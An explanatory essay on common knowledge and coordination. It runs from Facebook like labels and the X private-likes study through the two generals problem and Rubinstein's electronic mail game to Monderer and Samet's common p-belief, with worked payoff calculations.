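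Ann and Bob do have common knowledge that the label has this limit. The like is not mutual knowledge of order 2 in any of the five states, and an event that holds in every state is always common knowledge. So if both understand how the label works, they can be sure in advance that it will not give them mutual knowledge of the like beyond order 1.

Suppose the platform showed every like to every friend immediately and without fail, everybody always noticed, and Ann and Bob both understood all this. That would rule out the states "unseen", "Ann only" and "Bob only", leaving "no like" and "both", which Ann and Bob could each tell apart. Fred's like would be a public event, and so common knowledge. Ann's label would have the same words as before, but she could now work out from her own screen what was on Bob's.

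Even on this imaginary platform, Ann would need to know that Bob is one of Fred's friends. In *Facebook and the epistemic logic of friendship*, Seligman, Liu and Girard built a formal logic for cases where people may be unsure who is friends with whom. In their running example, Peggy knows that Roger is cheating on his wife, Mona, and tells all her friends. Roger knows that Peggy gossips but doesn't know whether Mona is her friend, so he can't tell whether Mona knows about the affair.

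Seligman and his co-authors distinguish common knowledge among "Peggy's friends", whoever they are, from common knowledge among people on a list of names. Even if Mona and Nancy are Peggy's only friends, the first kind can exist without the second. Each may know that all of Peggy's friends have heard about Roger, that all of them know this, and so on, without knowing that the other is Peggy's friend. In the same way, "Fred's friends" could have common knowledge of his like even if Ann did not know whether Bob knew about it.

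Seligman and colleagues also distinguish public announcements from private ones. In their simplest model of a message to one person, everybody else knows that the person has received it if the sender was in a position to send it. They consider this unrealistic, so they add a fully private message, after which outsiders can't tell whether anyone sent anything. A label on Ann's screen is much more like the private message, since Bob can't tell whether she received it. Seligman and colleagues list liking among the Facebook features they had yet to model.

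### What an announcement would repair

The five-state model groups together all the reasons Bob might not see the label. In practice there are several, and they need different fixes.

Meta explains that Facebook's software collects the posts that a person could see, then uses thousands of signals about that person to predict which will interest them most. It does this for each person separately, so Ann and Bob may get different feeds even if they have all the same friends. They may also see the label at different times. If Ann sees it at noon and Bob sees it at nine in the evening, Bob learns of Fred's like too late for the meeting at seven.

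Suppose instead that Ann and Bob, each at home, happen to see the same post with the same label at the same minute. They still can't see each other looking at it, whereas the students who heard that Peter would be late could see one another listening.

The table compares the label with Grace standing in front of Ann and Bob and saying, "Fred liked my post."

| Obstacle | What Ann can't tell from the label | Does Grace's announcement remove it? |
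|---|---|---|
| **Personalised feeds** | Whether the label was in Bob's feed | Yes, because both hear the same words |
| **Unseen notices** | Whether Bob noticed it | Yes, if both are plainly listening |
| **Different viewing times** | Whether Bob has seen it yet | Yes, because both hear it at once |
| **No sight of other viewers** | Whether Bob knows that she has seen it | Yes, because they can see each other |
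| **Vague likes** | What Fred meant, and what Bob thinks he meant | No |

Removing one obstacle leaves the others in place. If the platform gave everyone identical feeds, Ann still couldn't tell when Bob had last opened his. If it made everyone look at eight o'clock, she would still have to trust that he hadn't put his phone down. Grace's announcement removes the first four obstacles at once because Ann and Bob are in the same place and can see that they are. If she left each of them the same voice message instead, they would have only mutual knowledge of order 1.

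### What a like means

Even if it were common knowledge that Fred tapped a button, it would still be unclear what he meant by it. *Please Like This Paper* (McDonald 2021) considers several answers. The obvious one is that a like means "I like this". Facebook introduced the button in 2009 so that people could tell friends they liked what those friends had shared. A court in Zurich also treated a like as an endorsement and ruled that liking a defamatory post can itself be defamation.

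McDonald rejects that reading. If a like made a statement, people might argue about whether it was true, as they do with posts, but nobody does. A like also doesn't always express a good feeling. An Instagram post announcing the death of the actor Chadwick Boseman had more than 19 million likes by March 2021. People sometimes like a friend's post that quotes a bigoted politician because they are glad the friend has drawn attention to the remark.

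McDonald concludes that a like has no fixed content and serves a social function, as a nod or a smile does. It lets the author know that somebody has seen the post, and it makes the author feel well regarded. But she notes that many people like their friends' posts out of duty, without really reading them. So Ann can't infer from the label that Fred supports the meeting or plans to attend, or even that he knows when it is.

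This ambiguity matters in the meeting game because Ann needs to know who will go. It also gets in the way of common knowledge, because Lewis's account requires people to expect each other to draw the same conclusions. If Ann reads Fred's like as "I'm coming" and Bob reads it as politeness towards Grace, they can have common knowledge of the like and still draw different conclusions from it. Grace can't fix this by reading the label aloud, because she doesn't know what Fred meant either.

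People can, however, agree to give likes a fixed meaning. If Grace had written "Like this if you're coming", Fred's like would answer her question, and everybody who had read the post would know what it meant. McDonald's argument is about likes in general and allows for such agreements. Other reactions are less vague even without an agreement. McDonald cites the philosopher Neri Marsili, who suggests that "haha" expresses amusement and "angry" expresses anger. On Facebook Reels, Meta finds that bubbles from love or laughter reactions lead to more comments and private shares than bubbles from likes. Meta takes this as a sign that these reactions express a stronger response, though videos that make people laugh may also be better videos.

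### How well people know their audience

If Grace could judge accurately who had seen her post, she might not need the platform to tell her. In *Quantifying the Invisible Audience in Social Networks*, Bernstein, Bakshy and colleagues (2013) tested how well Facebook users could do this by comparing their guesses with the company's logs. The logs covered posts that about 220,000 US users shared with their friends in June 2012. A friend counted as having seen a post if it stayed on their screen for at least 0.9 seconds.

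The researchers showed 589 people their own latest post and asked how many people had seen it. The median guess was 20 friends, but the median true figure was 78. People typically guessed 27% of their real audience. Another 542 people estimated how many people usually saw what they shared. Their median guess was 50, but a median of 180 friends had seen at least one of their posts in the previous month.

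Almost a quarter of the participants said they had guessed how many people saw their posts, and about a fifth had worked from the likes and comments they received. One person multiplied the number of likes by four. These methods were no more accurate than guessing, because posts with similar numbers of likes could have audiences of very different sizes. A count of likes is therefore poor evidence of how many people have seen a post, and it doesn't show who they are.

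The median post reached 24% of its author's friends, so a typical post was not even mutual knowledge of order 1 among all of them. If Grace knew that exactly 78 friends had seen her post, she still wouldn't know whether Bob was one of them.

These figures date from when Facebook's feed consisted mainly of friends' posts and actions. Repeating the comparison would require the same access to a platform's logs. According to *Twitter has a Binary Privacy Setting* (2022), audiences were even harder to judge on Twitter, where most posts were public and other people's interactions spread them further.

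It can also be useful that platforms don't show who has seen a post. Bernstein and colleagues point out that this gives people plausible deniability. Bob can skip the meeting and say he never saw the post, and Ann can't show otherwise.

### X hides the likers

In June 2024, X stopped showing third parties who had liked a post, which made it possible to study the effects of hiding that information. Until then, as Michigan Public explains, anyone could open a tab on a user's account and see everything that user had liked. X removed that tab for other people, but the person who liked a post and the post's author can still see the like. Haofei Wang, X's director of engineering, said the old system discouraged people from liking "edgy" posts because they feared retaliation from trolls or worried about their public image.

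X's owner, Elon Musk, announced a "massive increase in likes" on the day of the change and posted a chart of that afternoon. The whole platform was talking about likes that afternoon, so the chart is weak evidence of a lasting effect. *When "Likers" Go Private* (Chuai, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) covers a longer period, from eight weeks before the change to four weeks after it. The study uses 154,122 posts by 1,068 accounts, divided by how embarrassing or damaging it might be for someone to like them in public. The risky group included politicians, political influencers, people the Southern Poverty Law Center lists as extremists, and OnlyFans performers. The comparison group included actors, singers, gamers and technology influencers.

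Likes for the risky accounts hardly changed compared with likes for the others, although they should have risen if fear of onlookers had been holding people back. The estimated effect was a rise of 1.0%, with a 95% confidence interval from a fall of 2.3% to a rise of 4.3%. The researchers then compared likes with reposts on the risky accounts' own posts, since the change did not affect reposts directly. Likes fell by an estimated 1.0% relative to reposts, with an interval from a fall of 2.5% to a rise of 0.5%. This also counts against Musk's claim, because a general surge in likes would have raised them relative to reposts.

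In the first comparison, likes did rise for a few kinds of account, by an estimated 6% or so for the listed extremists and 12.5% for left-leaning political influencers. But actors, whose posts carry little risk, also gained 12.5%, and the gains for the risky accounts disappeared when Chuai's team compared likes with reposts. The team attributed the gains to differences between the kinds of account that had nothing to do with privacy.

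The researchers also asked 203 X users in the United States how likely they would be, on a scale from 0 to 100, to like posts on various topics if likes were public and if they were private. For posts about abortion, the average was 35.5 with public likes and 40.3 with private ones. On six controversial topics, including immigration and gun control, people rated themselves between 3 and 5 points more likely to like a post in private. Their ratings did not clearly change for art or for charities that fight hunger, but they did for pop culture.

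Chuai and colleagues conclude that privacy has no substantial effect on the group as a whole because the confidence intervals for the public and private averages overlap. This slightly understates their result. The same people answered under both conditions, so the average change within each person is the better test, and it shows a small but consistent increase. That increase did not appear on the platform, possibly because people did not act as they said they would, because a few very active or automated accounts produce most likes, or because people were already using second accounts for posts they would not like under their own names.

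The study gives good reason to doubt that hiding likers had a large effect on risky posts within four weeks, but it can't exclude a small one. The researchers treated anything within 1% either way as practically no change, and the intervals for their overall estimates extend beyond that. They also counted likes without seeing who gave them, so likes from heavy users and bots could have hidden a rise among ordinary users.

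The study is less relevant to common knowledge. A person who fears embarrassment has to worry about even one onlooker finding out, whether or not that onlooker knows what others know. X's change removed third parties' chance of getting this order-1 knowledge, but the post's author was still notified. Before the change, Ann and Bob could both have found Fred's like in his tab, but neither would have known that the other had looked. The study therefore compares a like that outsiders could look up with one that they couldn't, and in neither case does everybody know that everybody has seen the like. It also didn't measure whether onlookers had become less able to act together.

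About 47% of the survey's participants learned that likes had become private only when the researchers told them, while 43% had heard through the news or posts on X. Chuai's team argue that this ignorance is unlikely to fully explain why likes did not rise, because participants who already knew about the change gave much the same answers as everyone else. But all the participants knew the rule by the time they rated the posts, so their answers can't show what uninformed users did in June 2024.

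The five-state model assumes that Ann and Bob both understand who can see what, but many real users do not. An X user who doesn't know that likes are now private might assume that everybody can see that Fred liked a friend's post, and expect them to act accordingly, when only Fred and the author can see it.

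## Can replies and read receipts close the gap?

The label leaves Ann and Bob each unsure whether the other has seen it, so one might text the other to find out. Suppose Ann has seen the label and texts Bob, "Fred liked the post about the meeting." Bob replies, "Saw it." When Ann opens the reply, her phone sends Bob a read receipt. Messaging apps normally stop there, but imagine one that continues, with Bob's phone sending a receipt for the receipt, and so on. Each message counts as received only if the recipient has looked at it.

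| Latest message to get through | What it tells the person who gets it | Order of mutual knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| **Ann's text** | Bob learns that Ann knows about the like | 1 |
| **Bob's reply** | Ann learns that Bob knows | 2 |
| **Receipt for the reply** | Bob learns that Ann knows that he knows | 3 |
| **Receipt for the receipt** | Ann learns that Bob knows that she knows that he knows | 4 |

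Each message that gets through adds one order of mutual knowledge. But whoever sent the latest one can't tell whether it got through, so Ann and Bob always lack the next order. After a hundred messages, they have mutual knowledge of order 100 but not of order 101.

A reply still helps, since it raises their mutual knowledge from order 1, where the label left it, to order 2. Whether two orders or a hundred are enough depends on what they want to do. Computer scientists and economists have each studied a case in which no number of confirmations is enough.

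### Two generals and a messenger

The difficulty first arose for machines that have to agree on something over a link that sometimes loses messages. Akkoyunlu, Ekanadham and Huber described it in 1975 using two groups of gangsters, and Jim Gray described it in 1978 using two generals. It is now called the coordinated attack problem.

In Halpern and Moses's version, two divisions of an army are camped on separate hilltops above a valley where the enemy is waiting. They will win if they attack together, but either will lose if it attacks alone. The generals have no plan yet. General A wants to attack the next day, but neither general will attack without being sure that the other will too. They can communicate only by a messenger, who needs an hour for each trip and may get lost in the dark or be captured. On this night he gets through every time. How long will it take the generals to agree?

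Replies and read receipts never close the gap. General A sends the message "Let's attack at dawn", and General B receives it an hour later. But A doesn't know that B has it, and B wouldn't attack without it, so A won't attack yet. B therefore sends an acknowledgement, which also arrives. Now B knows that A is waiting for the acknowledgement but can't tell whether A has received it. A could acknowledge the acknowledgement, but then A wouldn't know whether B had received that.

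This shows only that one way of exchanging messages fails. To show that every other way fails too, suppose that some plan guaranteed a joint attack after a certain number of messages had arrived, say five. The general who sent the fifth doesn't know whether it arrived, and so must attack either way. The plan never lets one general attack alone, so the other must also attack either way. Four messages would therefore have been enough. The same argument removes the fourth message, then the third, and so on until none are left. But if no messages arrive, B has never heard of the attack and nobody attacks, so no such plan exists.

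### Why no finite order is enough

A finite order of mutual knowledge, however high, is not always enough. In the muddy children puzzle, order k is enough for the children to work out the answer if k of them are muddy. The generals can reach any finite order if enough messengers get through, but they still can't guarantee a joint attack. *A computer scientist looks at game theory* explains that such a guarantee requires common knowledge, which unreliable messages can't produce.

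Halpern and Moses prove both points. To show that a coordinated attack requires common knowledge, they suppose that each general follows a fixed plan, so that A does the same thing in any two states that A can't tell apart. When both are attacking, A is attacking in every state that A can't rule out. Since the plans never have one general attack alone, B is attacking in all of those states too, so A knows that both are attacking. By the same reasoning, B knows it as well. "Both are attacking" is therefore a public event, so it is common knowledge whenever it happens.

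The proof that messengers can't produce this common knowledge again removes messages one at a time. The sender of the last message to arrive can't tell the actual state from one in which that message was lost. The two states are therefore in the same cell of the meet, so the same things are common knowledge in both. The same argument applies to each earlier message. Anything that is common knowledge after a hundred deliveries would therefore also have been common knowledge if no messenger had arrived.

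Some things become common knowledge without messages. If both generals can see the same perfectly accurate clock, at five o'clock it becomes common knowledge that it is five o'clock. But without messages neither general attacks, so an attack can't be common knowledge, and no number of delivered messages can make it common knowledge. The only plans that guarantee neither general attacks alone are those in which neither ever attacks.

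Halpern and Moses show that no plan can guarantee even that if one general attacks, the other eventually will, let alone that they attack at the same moment. But if messengers get through with a known probability, the generals can make it very likely that if one attacks, the other will too. For example, A could send three messengers with the same order and attack at dawn regardless, while B attacks if at least one of them arrives. If each messenger has a 1 in 10 chance of capture, independently of the others, A has a 1 in 1,000 chance of attacking alone.

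### Everyone has to learn at once

Even if no message is lost, a text can't create common knowledge by itself, because it changes what only one person knows. Halpern and Moses also show that when a fact becomes common knowledge in a group, everyone's information must change at the same instant. Suppose a fact first became common knowledge between Ann and Bob when she opened his reply. Bob would then know that it was common knowledge. But nothing changed for Bob at that moment, so he must have known this just before as well. People know only what is true, so the fact was already common knowledge before Ann opened the reply, which contradicts the assumption.

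Even a network that never loses a message can fail to give people common knowledge if they can't tell how long delivery took. In Halpern and Moses's example, a link between two processors, R2 and D2, delivers each message either immediately or after a fixed delay. Suppose Ann and Bob have such a link with a one-minute delay, and Ann texts Bob at noon without saying when she sent it. By 12:01 she can be sure that he has the text. For all Bob knows, she sent it at the moment he got it, so he has to wait a minute after that to be sure that she is sure. He may not have got it until 12:01, so Ann has to wait until 12:02 to be sure that he is sure that she is sure. Each further level takes another minute, and common knowledge requires infinitely many levels.

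The problem is uncertainty about the delay, not the delay itself. If every text took exactly one minute, and this was common knowledge, Ann's noon text would become common knowledge at 12:01. A shared clock would also solve the problem, because Ann could write "I am sending this at noon", and at 12:01 both would know that the minute was up.

In real systems, there is always some doubt about when each machine started and how long each message took. Halpern and Moses prove that with even a tiny amount of this uncertainty, nothing new can become common knowledge. They apply this to people too. The muddy children may all hear their father, but they won't all take in his words at precisely the same instant, so strictly speaking his announcement never becomes common knowledge.

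Yet computers do reach agreements, and the muddy children do seem to know that they all heard. Halpern and Moses argue that people can safely act as if they had common knowledge, as long as nothing they ever learn will contradict it. The children will never find out that one of them understood a fraction of a second late, and nothing they have to do depends on that delay.

### Common knowledge with a time allowance

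For cases where timing does matter, Halpern and Moses define three weaker kinds of common knowledge, each of which lets people learn the fact at different times.

| Kind | When each person learns the fact | What can produce it | What it lets people do |
|---|---|---|---|
| **ε-common knowledge** | Within a time ε of everyone else | A broadcast that reaches everyone within ε of one another | Act within ε of one another |
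| **Timestamped common knowledge** | By an agreed time on their own clock | Delivery by a deadline, with clocks that nearly agree | Act at the agreed time by their own clocks |
| **Eventual common knowledge** | Sooner or later | A broadcast that is certain to reach everyone, however slowly | All act in the end |

Suppose a group chat delivers every message to every member five to seven seconds after someone sends it, and all the members know this and look at their phones constantly. Anyone who reads a message from Grace knows that the others have read it or will within two seconds, and that they know the same about everyone else. Five seconds after Grace sends it, the message is therefore ε-common knowledge, with ε equal to two seconds. That is enough for a group that wants to leave for the meeting at roughly the same time.

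Even a short allowed delay can cause trouble. When a database has copies in several places, the copies usually record a transaction at slightly different times. Until every copy has recorded it, two copies may contain different records of what has happened, and anyone who has to act on them may act inconsistently.

Halpern and Moses define all three kinds in the circular way that Barwise preferred for ordinary common knowledge. A fact is ε-common knowledge if everyone comes to know, within ε of one another, both the fact and that it is ε-common knowledge. The coordinated attack problem shows why an endless list of orders of mutual knowledge cannot always replace this kind of definition. If the generals acknowledge messages for ever and every messenger arrives, they eventually reach each finite order of mutual knowledge that General A favours an attack. But they never have eventual common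 knowledge of that fact, because they would not have it without the messengers, and unreliable messengers can't create it. Weakening the timing requirement therefore doesn't help the generals, because their messages may never arrive.

### The electronic mail game

The generals insist on certainty, which few people do. In *The Electronic Mail Game*, the economist Rubinstein (1989) instead let his players weigh possible gains and losses by their probabilities. Two players, here called Ann and Bob, each choose between a safe action and a risky one. The world is in either state a or state b, and b has probability p, which is less than one half. The payoffs depend on two positive numbers, M for a success and L for a loss, with L greater than M.

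| Choices | Payoffs in state a | Payoffs in state b |
|---|---|---|
| **Both safe** | M each | 0 each |
| **Both risky** | 0 each | M each |
| **One safe, one risky** | 0 for the safe player, −L for the risky one | 0 for the safe player, −L for the risky one |

So the players want to match each other's choice, on the safe action in state a and on the risky one in state b. If state b is common knowledge, both taking the risk is an equilibrium, since either player would drop from M to 0 by switching. Both playing safe is also an equilibrium, just as both staying at home is in the meeting game. Subtracting 3, Ann's payoff for staying at home, from each payoff in the meeting game gives exactly the state b payoffs, with M = 1 and L = 3.

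Only Ann learns the state. In state a, the computers send nothing. In state b, Ann's computer automatically emails Bob's, Bob's automatically confirms, Ann's confirms the confirmation, and so on. Each message has the same small chance e of getting lost, and the exchange stops when one does. Each player then sees only how many messages their own computer sent, and chooses an action.

Here are the first few possibilities with e = 0.1.

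| What happened | Ann's screen | Bob's screen | Chance if the state is b | Order of mutual knowledge that it is b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **State a** | 0 | 0 | – | – |
| **First message lost** | 1 | 0 | 0.1 | None, as Bob doesn't know |
| **Second message lost** | 1 | 1 | 0.09 | 1 |
| **Third message lost** | 2 | 1 | 0.081 | 2 |
| **Fourth message lost** | 2 | 2 | 0.0729 | 3 |

In each row, one of the players can't rule out the row above it. If Ann's screen shows 1, either the first or the second message got lost. If Bob's screen shows 1, it was the second or the third.

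### Why nobody ever takes the risk

Suppose that Ann plays safe when she knows that the state is a. This seems reasonable because, in state a, the risky action never has a higher payoff than the safe one and may have a much lower one. Rubinstein has to assume it because there is also an odd equilibrium in which both players take the risk whatever they know. Let M = 1, L = 2 and p = 0.4. We can now work down the table.

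1. **Bob's screen shows 0.** Either the state is a, with probability 0.6, or it is b and the first message got lost, with probability 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.04. So Bob puts the chance of state a at 0.6/0.64, or about 0.94, and in that state Ann plays safe. Playing safe earns him about 0.94 on average, and taking the risk would lose him about 1.8 even if Ann took it too in state b. He plays safe.
2. **Ann's screen shows 1.** She knows that the state is b, but has had no confirmation. Her message got lost with probability 0.1, or it arrived and Bob's confirmation got lost with probability 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. So the chance that her own message went missing is 0.1/0.19, or about 0.53. If it did, Bob's screen shows 0 and he plays safe. Even if he would take the risk in the other case, she can expect at most 0.47 × 1 − 0.53 × 2, or about −0.58, from taking it herself. Playing safe gives her 0, so she plays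 safe.
3. **Bob's screen shows 1.** He knows that the state is b, and he knows that Ann knows. But his confirmation has gone unanswered. By the same sum, he puts the chance that it got lost at 0.09/0.171, which is again about 0.53. If it did, Ann's screen shows 1 and she plays safe, as step 2 showed. He can therefore expect at most −0.58 from the risky action, and he plays safe too.

The next step is for Ann's screen showing 2, then Bob's showing 2, and so on. The sum is the same every time. A player whose last message has gone unconfirmed considers two explanations, that this message got lost or that it arrived and the reply got lost. Their probabilities are in the proportion e to (1 − e)e, so the chance that the player's own message got lost is

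e / (e + (1 − e)e) = 1 / (2 − e).

This probability is always more than one half. Since L is greater than M, a more than even chance of losing L outweighs a less than even chance of gaining M, so both players play safe however many messages have arrived.

A more reliable network doesn't solve the problem. If only one message in a million went missing, the players would usually exchange an enormous number of messages but still end up in the same position. By the time they have to choose, they know that the exchange has stopped, so some message must have been lost. A player who got no reply can't tell whether their own last message was lost or the reply to it was. Their own message is always slightly more likely to be the lost one, because the reply could get lost only if their message had arrived.

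The loss can be large. With e = 0.1, the first ten messages all arrive about 35% of the time in state b, giving the players mutual knowledge of at least order 10. They would then get 1 each if both took the risk, but instead they get nothing.

The same reasoning would keep Ann and Bob at home if their phones went on confirming receipts until one got lost. Suppose that Bob would stay at home if he heard nothing from Ann, and that each message had a 1 in 10 chance of getting lost. If Ann's text went unanswered, the chance that Bob had received it would be about 0.47. She could then expect at most 4 × 0.47, or about 1.9, from going to the meeting, against 3 for staying in, so she would stay in. If Bob's reply went unanswered, he would have to consider that it might not have reached Ann and that she would then stay in.

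### Would anyone really reason like this?

Rubinstein calls the example paradoxical. A player who has seen many confirmations is practically sure that the other knows the state, and most people would expect that player to take the risk. But according to the analysis, the player won't take it even after a thousand confirmations, whereas with common knowledge, both taking the risk would be an equilibrium. Rubinstein suspected that intuition and the analysis conflict because the argument uses mathematical induction and human reasoning does not.

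Suppose the players begin with the sensible plan of taking the risk whenever their own screen shows at least 1. Ann would abandon the plan if her screen showed 1, because Bob's would probably show 0. If Bob foresaw that, he would abandon it when his own screen showed 1. If Ann foresaw that, she would abandon it when hers showed 2. The induction takes 33 such steps to reach the case where Ann's screen shows 17, and she has to expect Bob to have followed 32 of them.

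She can rationally doubt that Bob has carried out every step of the reasoning. With M = 1 and L = 2, the risk is worth taking if she thinks there is more than a 2/3 chance that he will take it too. If she thinks he probably gave up reasoning after five or six steps, she should go ahead, and she will probably be right. Later economists have built formal models of players who carry out only some of the steps. Lederman traces the paradox to the assumption that the players have common knowledge of each other's rationality.

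On this view, the logic of the game is sound but does not describe real people. That is more convincing for long exchanges than for short ones. If Ann's screen shows 1, she only needs to notice that Bob may well have heard nothing, which takes little reasoning. She is in much the same position as someone who has sent an important text and had no answer.

*Coordination in an email game without "almost common knowledge"* offers a different kind of reply, that the problem lies in how the messages travel. In its version, a mediator informs both players in the same way, instead of leaving one to inform the other. Suppose that in state b the mediator sends each player one message, and that each message has a 1 in 10 chance of getting lost, independently of the other. If Ann gets hers, she thinks there is a 0.9 chance that Bob has his. If he takes the risk whenever he gets a message, she can expect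 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 2 = 0.7 from doing the same. It is now an equilibrium for both to take the risk when they get a message, although the state is never more than mutual knowledge of order 1. The paper concludes that the design of the communication matters more than how many levels of knowledge it creates. Even in Rubinstein's own set-up, the players would do better if Ann's computer sent one message and Bob's never confirmed it, because she would then have no missing confirmation to worry about.

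Not every change to the set-up solves the problem, however. According to *Faulty Communication*, the failure persists when the messages have more realistic timing, and when there are more than two players who meet publicly but never all together. It may also persist when the players can choose whether to communicate. So the result doesn't depend on having two computers that confirm messages automatically.

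The game was a problem for economists who had hoped a long finite list could substitute for common knowledge. In *Relaxing Common Belief for Social Networks*, Burrell and Schoenebeck (2020) describe cutting the list off after many levels as an early attempt to make the theory realistic, and say that examples like Rubinstein's showed players in such models behaving "unexpectedly and unrealistically". In the same year as Rubinstein's article, Dov Monderer and Dov Samet proposed keeping every level but weakening the requirement at each, so that people need only believe, with at least some probability p, what common knowledge would require them to know.

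## How close to common knowledge is close enough?

You can weaken common knowledge by cutting the endless list off at some finite order, but players of the electronic mail game can have mutual knowledge of order 100 and still play safe. Monderer and Samet instead keep the whole list and replace "knows" throughout with "believes with probability at least p". A fact that meets this weaker condition at every order is common p-belief.

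### Evident p-belief

This list is endless too, so Monderer and Samet also gave a definition that people can check without going through it. To p-believe something is to give it a probability of at least p. An event is an evident p-belief if everyone p-believes it whenever it happens. This is the probabilistic counterpart of a public event, which everyone knows whenever it happens. A fact is common p-belief at a state if some evident p-belief event happens there and everyone p-believes the fact whenever that event happens. Monderer and Samet proved that this definition is equivalent to the endless list.

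The riverside path is dry at river levels 1 to 4 and under water at level 5. Ann's gauge shows "1 or 2", "3 or 4" or "5", and Bob's shows "1", "2 or 3" or "4 or 5". It is never common knowledge that the path is dry. At level 1, Ann can't rule out level 2, where Bob couldn't rule out 3, where Ann couldn't rule out 4, where Bob couldn't rule out 5. The same reasoning reaches level 5 in fewer steps from levels 2, 3 and 4.

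If all five levels are equally likely and p is 3/4, the dry path is still not common p-belief at any level. When Bob's gauge shows "4 or 5", he gives the dry path a probability of only one half, and at each further link in the chain the probability is again one half.

But suppose that each level is ten times rarer than the one below it. When Bob's gauge shows "4 or 5", he thinks the river is at 4 with probability 10/11, or about 0.91. So whenever the river is at levels 1 to 4, both of them are at least 90% sure that it is. That makes "the level is 4 or lower" an evident 0.9-belief, and the dry path is common 0.9-belief at all four levels, even at level 4, where Bob doesn't know that the path is dry. Unlike knowledge, p-belief can be mistaken: at level 5, Bob is still about 91% sure that the path is dry when it isn't.

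### What people can do with common p-belief

An equilibrium is strict if anyone who departs from it alone does worse, as Ann does when she drops from 4 to 3 by staying at home while Bob goes. Morris and Shin (1996) explain Monderer and Samet's main result in *Approximate Common Knowledge and Co-ordination*. In a game with a finite number of players and choices, for any strict equilibrium there is some p below 1 at which people can still play that equilibrium when the payoffs are only common p-belief. In the meeting game, p is 3/4.

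Suppose Ann and Bob each find out for themselves whether there is a meeting, and plan to go exactly when the meeting is common 3/4-belief between them. When it is, Ann is at least 75% sure of that, because common p-belief is always an evident p-belief. If she is right, Bob will go too. So she gives at least a 75% chance to his going, which is enough for her to go, and Bob can reason the same way.

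For games with two choices, *Review on Common Beliefs* (Oyama, 2018) shows that a plan for when to take the risky action is an equilibrium only if everyone who takes it under the plan gives at least probability p to the others taking it too. Such plans therefore need common p-belief to work. Monderer and Samet's approach also extends Aumann's theorem about estimates. If two people start from the same probabilities, and their current estimates are common p-belief with p near 1, the estimates must be nearly equal.

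For two people, you can write common knowledge as a pair of chains. In the first, Ann knows the fact, Ann knows that Bob knows it, Ann knows that Bob knows that she knows it, and so on. The second is the matching chain that starts from Bob. Under certainty, the chains are equivalent to the "everyone knows" list, but Morris (1999), in *Approximate common knowledge revisited*, shows that this equivalence fails when certainty is replaced by probability.

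Morris's example has six equally likely states. Ann's cells are {1, 2}, {3}, {4} and {5, 6}, Bob's are {1, 3, 4} and {2, 5, 6}, and the fact holds at states 1, 2 and 3. At state 3, every link of both chains holds with p = 0.6. But Ann and Bob both 0.6-believe the fact only at states 1 and 3, and they both 0.6-believe that they both believe it only at state 3. The next level of the "everyone" list holds at no state, so the fact is common 0.6-belief nowhere. The chains and the list differ because Ann can be 60% sure of one thing and 60% sure of another without being 60% sure of both together. Equilibrium depends on the stricter "everyone" list, and Morris constructs cases in which the chains hold almost all the time and common p-belief never does.

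### The label with probabilities

In the five-state model of the label "Fred liked this", Fred's like never gets beyond mutual knowledge of order 1. We can use probabilities to work out how much that matters. The calculation here applies Monderer and Samet's definitions to the meeting game and is not from the literature.

Suppose Ann and Bob can learn of the meeting only from the label. The platform shows it to each of them independently with probability r, which they both know, and anyone who is shown the label notices it. If Ann sees the label, she thinks the probability that Bob has seen it is r. If he goes whenever he sees it, going is worth 4r to her, and staying is worth 3.

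| Probability of showing the label | Worth of going, for someone who sees it | Best choice |
|---|---|---|
| **0.3** | 1.2 | Stay |
| **0.75** | 3 | Either |
| **0.95** | 3.8 | Go, if the other would |

At 0.3, Ann should stay even if she is sure that Bob will go when he sees the label, so staying is the only equilibrium. At 0.95, it is an equilibrium for both to go when they see the label. They both see it and go about 90% of the time, and one of them goes alone about 10% of the time. Staying is also an equilibrium, because if Ann expects Bob to ignore the label, going is worth nothing to her, and the same is true for him.

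If each person has a 0.95 chance of having seen the label given that the other has, then when both have seen it, each is 95% sure that both have. "Both saw it" is then an evident 0.95-belief, and Fred's like is common 0.95-belief, although neither person knows that the other knows about it. That missing second-order knowledge would not keep them at home. People stay home because there is only a small chance that the other person has seen the same thing. Bernstein and colleagues found that the median Facebook post reached 24% of its author's friends. If the label also had a 24% chance of reaching the other person, the expected payoff from going would be 0.96.

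### When the reach is unknown, or the showings go together

Real users don't know the probability that the platform will show someone the label. Suppose that on some evenings the platform promotes the post heavily and shows each person the label with probability 0.95, and on other evenings with probability 0.3. Ann and Bob think the two kinds of evening are equally likely, so the average probability is 0.625. If they knew that the probability was 0.625 every evening, going would be worth only 2.5.

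But seeing the label is evidence to Ann that the platform is pushing it. Once she has seen it, the chance of a big push rises from 0.5 to 0.95/(0.95 + 0.3), or 0.76. The chance that Bob has seen it is then 0.76 × 0.95 + 0.24 × 0.3, or about 0.79, so going is worth about 3.2. Uncertainty about the reach therefore helps them here.

Seeing the label stops helping if big pushes are rare. If only one evening in four has one, Ann puts the chance that Bob has seen the label at about 0.63 and stays at home. She stays at home even on the evenings of a big push, when both could have gone if they had known about it. With these numbers, a big push has to happen on at least 42% of evenings for seeing the label to be reason enough to go. People's guesses may be less accurate than Ann's, because the Facebook users whom Bernstein and colleagues asked typically guessed that their audience was about a quarter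 of its real size.

The uncertain push helps because it makes the two showings correlated. Correlation can also help on its own. Suppose the platform shows the label to both of them 27% of the time, to Ann alone 3% of the time and to Bob alone 3% of the time. Each sees it only 30% of the time, but whoever sees it is 90% sure that the other has, and going is worth 3.6. Coles and Shorrer (2012), in *Correlation in the multiplayer electronic mail game*, similarly find that people may be able to act together if the arrivals of their messages are correlated enough.

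A low reach is therefore no obstacle if the label reaches the same people together. What matters is the chance that Bob saw the label *given that Ann did*. If the showings are independent, this chance equals the reach. It can be much higher if the platform tends to show the label to both friends or neither, and lower if it tends to show the label to one instead of the other.

A label that reaches nearly everyone may also fail because a like is ambiguous. Suppose the label reaches Bob with probability 0.95, but if he sees it, there is a 1 in 4 chance that he takes Fred's like as politeness and stays home. Ann then puts the probability that he goes at 0.71, which makes going worth only 2.85 to her, so she stays home even though she is almost certain that he has seen the label.

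### One message against a chain of confirmations

Common p-belief also explains why the players of the electronic mail game never take the risk. Suppose again that Ann texts Bob, that their phones confirm every message but lose one in ten, and that Bob can't go unless he hears of the meeting from her. Once the text arrives, both believe that there is a meeting. For both to believe that both believe it, Ann needs Bob's reply, because without it she puts the chance that he got her text at only 0.47. The next order of belief requires Bob to get her confirmation of his reply, and each order after that requires one more message. The exchange always stops at some point, so the orders of belief do too. Morris and Shin show that the news never becomes common p-belief for any p of one half or more, however reliable the messages are.

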